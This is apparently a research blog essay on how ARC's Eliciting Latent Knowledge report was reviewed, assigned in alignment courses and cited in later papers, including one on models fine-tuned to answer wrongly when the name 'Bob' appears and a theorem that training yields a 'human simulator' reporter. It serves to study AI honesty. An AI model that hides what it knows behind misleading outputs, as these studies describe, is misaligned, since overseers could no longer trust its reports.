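The other reviewer, Vaniver, had written about the technical side elsewhere and concentrated on how ARC presented the problem. Vaniver thought the report explained itself very well, gave people a way to think about solutions, and got many of them to look at the same thing at the same time. Vaniver considered it one of the most important posts of 2021 in its effect on the growth of the AI safety community. Vaniver added that the wider audience may not appreciate how old the problem is, but still credited the authors for their "excellent packaging".

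A moderator who had wanted to feature the post made a similar point about Christiano's writing, saying that his posts usually felt like a single ingredient for an unknown recipe and that this report was one of the first full meals. At least some regular readers of the forum, then, could understand the original without a retelling.

These reviews are favorable impressions, and people who had found the report unhelpful had little reason to come back a year later and review it. The announcement by Christiano and colleagues had 230 points on LessWrong by June 2026, but that doesn't show how many people voted, because some members' votes count for more than others'. The AI Alignment Forum also includes the announcement in its "Books of LessWrong" selection. The announcement takes a minute to read, so people were presumably voting for the linked report or its reputation.

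### Reading groups, talks and project pages

A reading group at Oregon State University took up the report itself. Quintin Pope sent the group's mailing list a link to the Google document and invited them to discuss it at their usual Friday meeting, because one member was interested. The stored invitation is undated, and it is unclear how many people came or how much of the report they had read.

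Pope described the report by pasting in its opening paragraphs. AISafety.info and LessWrong's wiki reproduce the same passage, and TYPE III AUDIO uses it to introduce the narration of the report it recorded for a course. This is probably the most widely copied part of the report. It is accurate, since the authors wrote it, but it leaves out that they want answers only to unambiguous questions.

Christiano presented the problem to students in a speaker series at Harvard and MIT. His abstract, which Adrian Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves out the vault. Its example is a model that predicts the next frame of a video and might do so by working out where things are and how fast they are moving. Christiano argues that eliciting such knowledge would go much of the way toward deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in "straightforward" cases, when it is fairly clear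 what the model knows and how to put that into human terms. The abstract also mentions the worst case. So this retelling, by one of the report's authors, kept the limit to straightforward cases that several written retellings lost. People could attend in person or by webinar. The forum page lists nobody as going and one person as "maybe", but registration was on another site, so the page doesn't show how many people attended.

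EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, has a project page on ELK that credits Christiano and colleagues with having "identified" the problem. The report itself says that other researchers had been pointing to similar problems for ten years, so this is the misunderstanding Vaniver had in mind. The page calls the report comprehensive and summarizes the problem by saying that there is no sure way to understand what trained models believe, so people may be unable to recover things that a model knows and they don't. Its examples are about language models, which repeat false things that humans write because they learn to continue human text. Alexander had opened his essay with the same difficulty.

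Readers can still reach the original by following the links from these pages. AISafety.info, for instance, links to both the report and Hobbhahn's summary. The report is more than 100 pages long and the summary is about 5,000 words, so many newcomers probably chose the summary.

### What the courses assigned

AGI Safety Fundamentals was an eight-week course in which groups of four to six people discussed readings each week. Richard Ngo, who had asked on the forum why the report models people as Bayes nets, compiled the reading list. The 2022 version, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, lists the report last among twelve optional further readings for the week on interpretability, and describes ELK as a possible long-term goal for interpretability research. Ngo suggested reading only to the end of the section on ontology identification, on page 38, and allowed an hour for it.

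The part Ngo suggested reading is a little over a third of the report. It covers the SmartVault, the two reporters and the attempts to get better training data, but stops before the regularizers and all the appendices. Students who did everything Ngo suggested would not have reached the kind of strategy that ARC most wanted from contest entrants, or the appendix on what narrow answers are for. Even so, Ngo listed writing a contest proposal as an idea for a final project. That idea was still on the list when it advertised a course starting in February 2023, a year after ARC stopped taking entries.

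The report was more important in a follow-up course for people who had already studied deep learning and reinforcement learning. Ngo's *Alignment 201 curriculum*, which was out by mid-October 2022, made ELK one of three tracks for weeks six and seven. BlueDot Impact, the training organization that now runs these courses, still had the track's reading list, *Unit 6*, online in March 2026. The list has the report, the competition, the contest rules and ARC's later paper on heuristic arguments, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It allows an hour and twenty minutes for all four, which is not enough time to read the whole report.

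Probably few people took this track. Ngo at first meant the curriculum mainly for independent reading, and recommended that most people planning to work on alignment get much more machine learning experience before reading all of it. Readers could choose agent foundations or the science of deep learning instead.

After that, the report became less prominent in the reading lists. In the 2023 course, BlueDot Impact kept the report as an optional resource, with Ngo's description but without the page limit. In a later version, it listed the report as one of 21 optional readings on mechanistic interpretability, next to Christiano's post on anomaly detection.

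BlueDot Impact now runs four courses, according to Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, and Alignment 201 isn't one of them. The closest successor is the 30-hour *Technical AI Safety*, whose description covers interpretability, evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight but doesn't mention ELK. Its main unit on interpretability in practice, *Unit 4*, doesn't include the ELK report even as an optional reading. Students read about probing classifiers, which are small models trained to read facts from a network's internal state, and about auditing language models for hidden objectives.

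MAIA, a student group at MIT, has made much the same change. Week 6 of its 2026 course covers techniques for finding out what models "think but don't say", which is close to a definition of latent knowledge. The report is not among that week's 8 recommended or 15 further readings. Courses still teach versions of the problem, but a student who started in 2026 could learn a lot about it without coming across the name ELK or the vault.

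### How later papers cite it

An academic paper can cite the report as the source of the problem and still define the problem differently. Mallen and Belrose (2023), both at EleutherAI, describe ELK as a search for patterns in a network's activations that reliably reflect the facts, including when the network's "overt output is false or misleading".

To study this, they fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors on math questions whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple probes on the models' internal activations and recovered the correct answers, including on harder problems than the probes had seen in training. This is a reasonable way to make the problem measurable, since the researchers know the right answers. But it differs from the SmartVault example, where the predictor forecasts the footage correctly. A reader who learned ELK from this definition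 would think of a model whose outputs contradict what it knows.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, shows that some researchers still go back to the source. Friedl and colleagues define ELK as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system "which honestly reports its beliefs". They cite the Google document, with its address, for the problem, and later work, including Mallen and Belrose's, for methods and test models. They also quote the report and point out that Christiano and colleagues don't specify whether "latent" means hidden from the AI or hidden from the people asking, which only a close reader would be likely to notice.

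They separate honesty from truth. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the AI itself considers most probable:

Pr_A(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes), for every possible value ŷ

Here Y is the fact in question, y is the answer, and Pr_A is probability according to the AI's own model of the world. If an AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the sun was shining and therefore answers "sunny", the AI is honest even if it was cloudy.

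They prove two main results about the human simulator, which they call an evaluation simulator because the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator.

The first result is stronger than what Christiano and colleagues say because Friedl and colleagues count an AI as fully capable only if it gets the best possible training score. This excludes any direct translator that disagrees with a mistaken label. Christiano and colleagues thought a good enough training method could work despite a few such labels.

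The second result proves the original tie between the two reporters. It applies to training strategies that are indifferent between AIs with equally good scores. ARC proposed regularizers to avoid this indifference, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, though people who see only the title could easily think it does.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people questioning it describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside ontology identification, the part of ELK that takes up most of the 2021 report. They acknowledge this and list it as future work. They ask what an honest answer would mean if the question were about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

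One paper can't show how researchers usually cite the problem in 2025 and 2026. To find out, someone would have to collect the papers that use the term and check whether each cites the Google document, the forum notice or later papers. Even then, a citation wouldn't show that the researchers had read the document, because people often cite documents they know only from someone else's account.

### What would show how many people read it

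There seems to be no survey of where alignment researchers first heard of ELK, and no published count of the report's readers. My best guess is that a few hundred people worked through a large part of it, mostly in 2022 and mostly because of the contest. Far more must have read about it on Astral Codex Ten, though most of that blog's readers don't do alignment research.

The biggest uncertainty is how many people on courses read the report. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. If 1% of them read it, that is about 100 people, and 5% would be about 500, which matches Akash's higher figure. These percentages are not based on data, and many of the 10,000 took courses on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

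Some of the missing numbers may already exist. BlueDot's site lets learners mark readings as complete, so its records might show how many marked the report. ARC knows who entered the contest, and LessWrong and Alexander could look up how often people opened their pages. Page views would still not show how much of a page each visitor read, or how carefully.

A short survey of people working on alignment would better show who read the report if it tested what they remember as well as asking what they read. It could ask whether ELK would be solved if people labeled every training clip correctly. Anyone who had followed the report's main argument would answer no, while someone who knew the problem only from AISafety.info's account of labeling mistakes might well answer yes. Another question could be whether the vault's AI gains anything when a thief takes the diamond, which it does in Alexander's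 version but not in the report.
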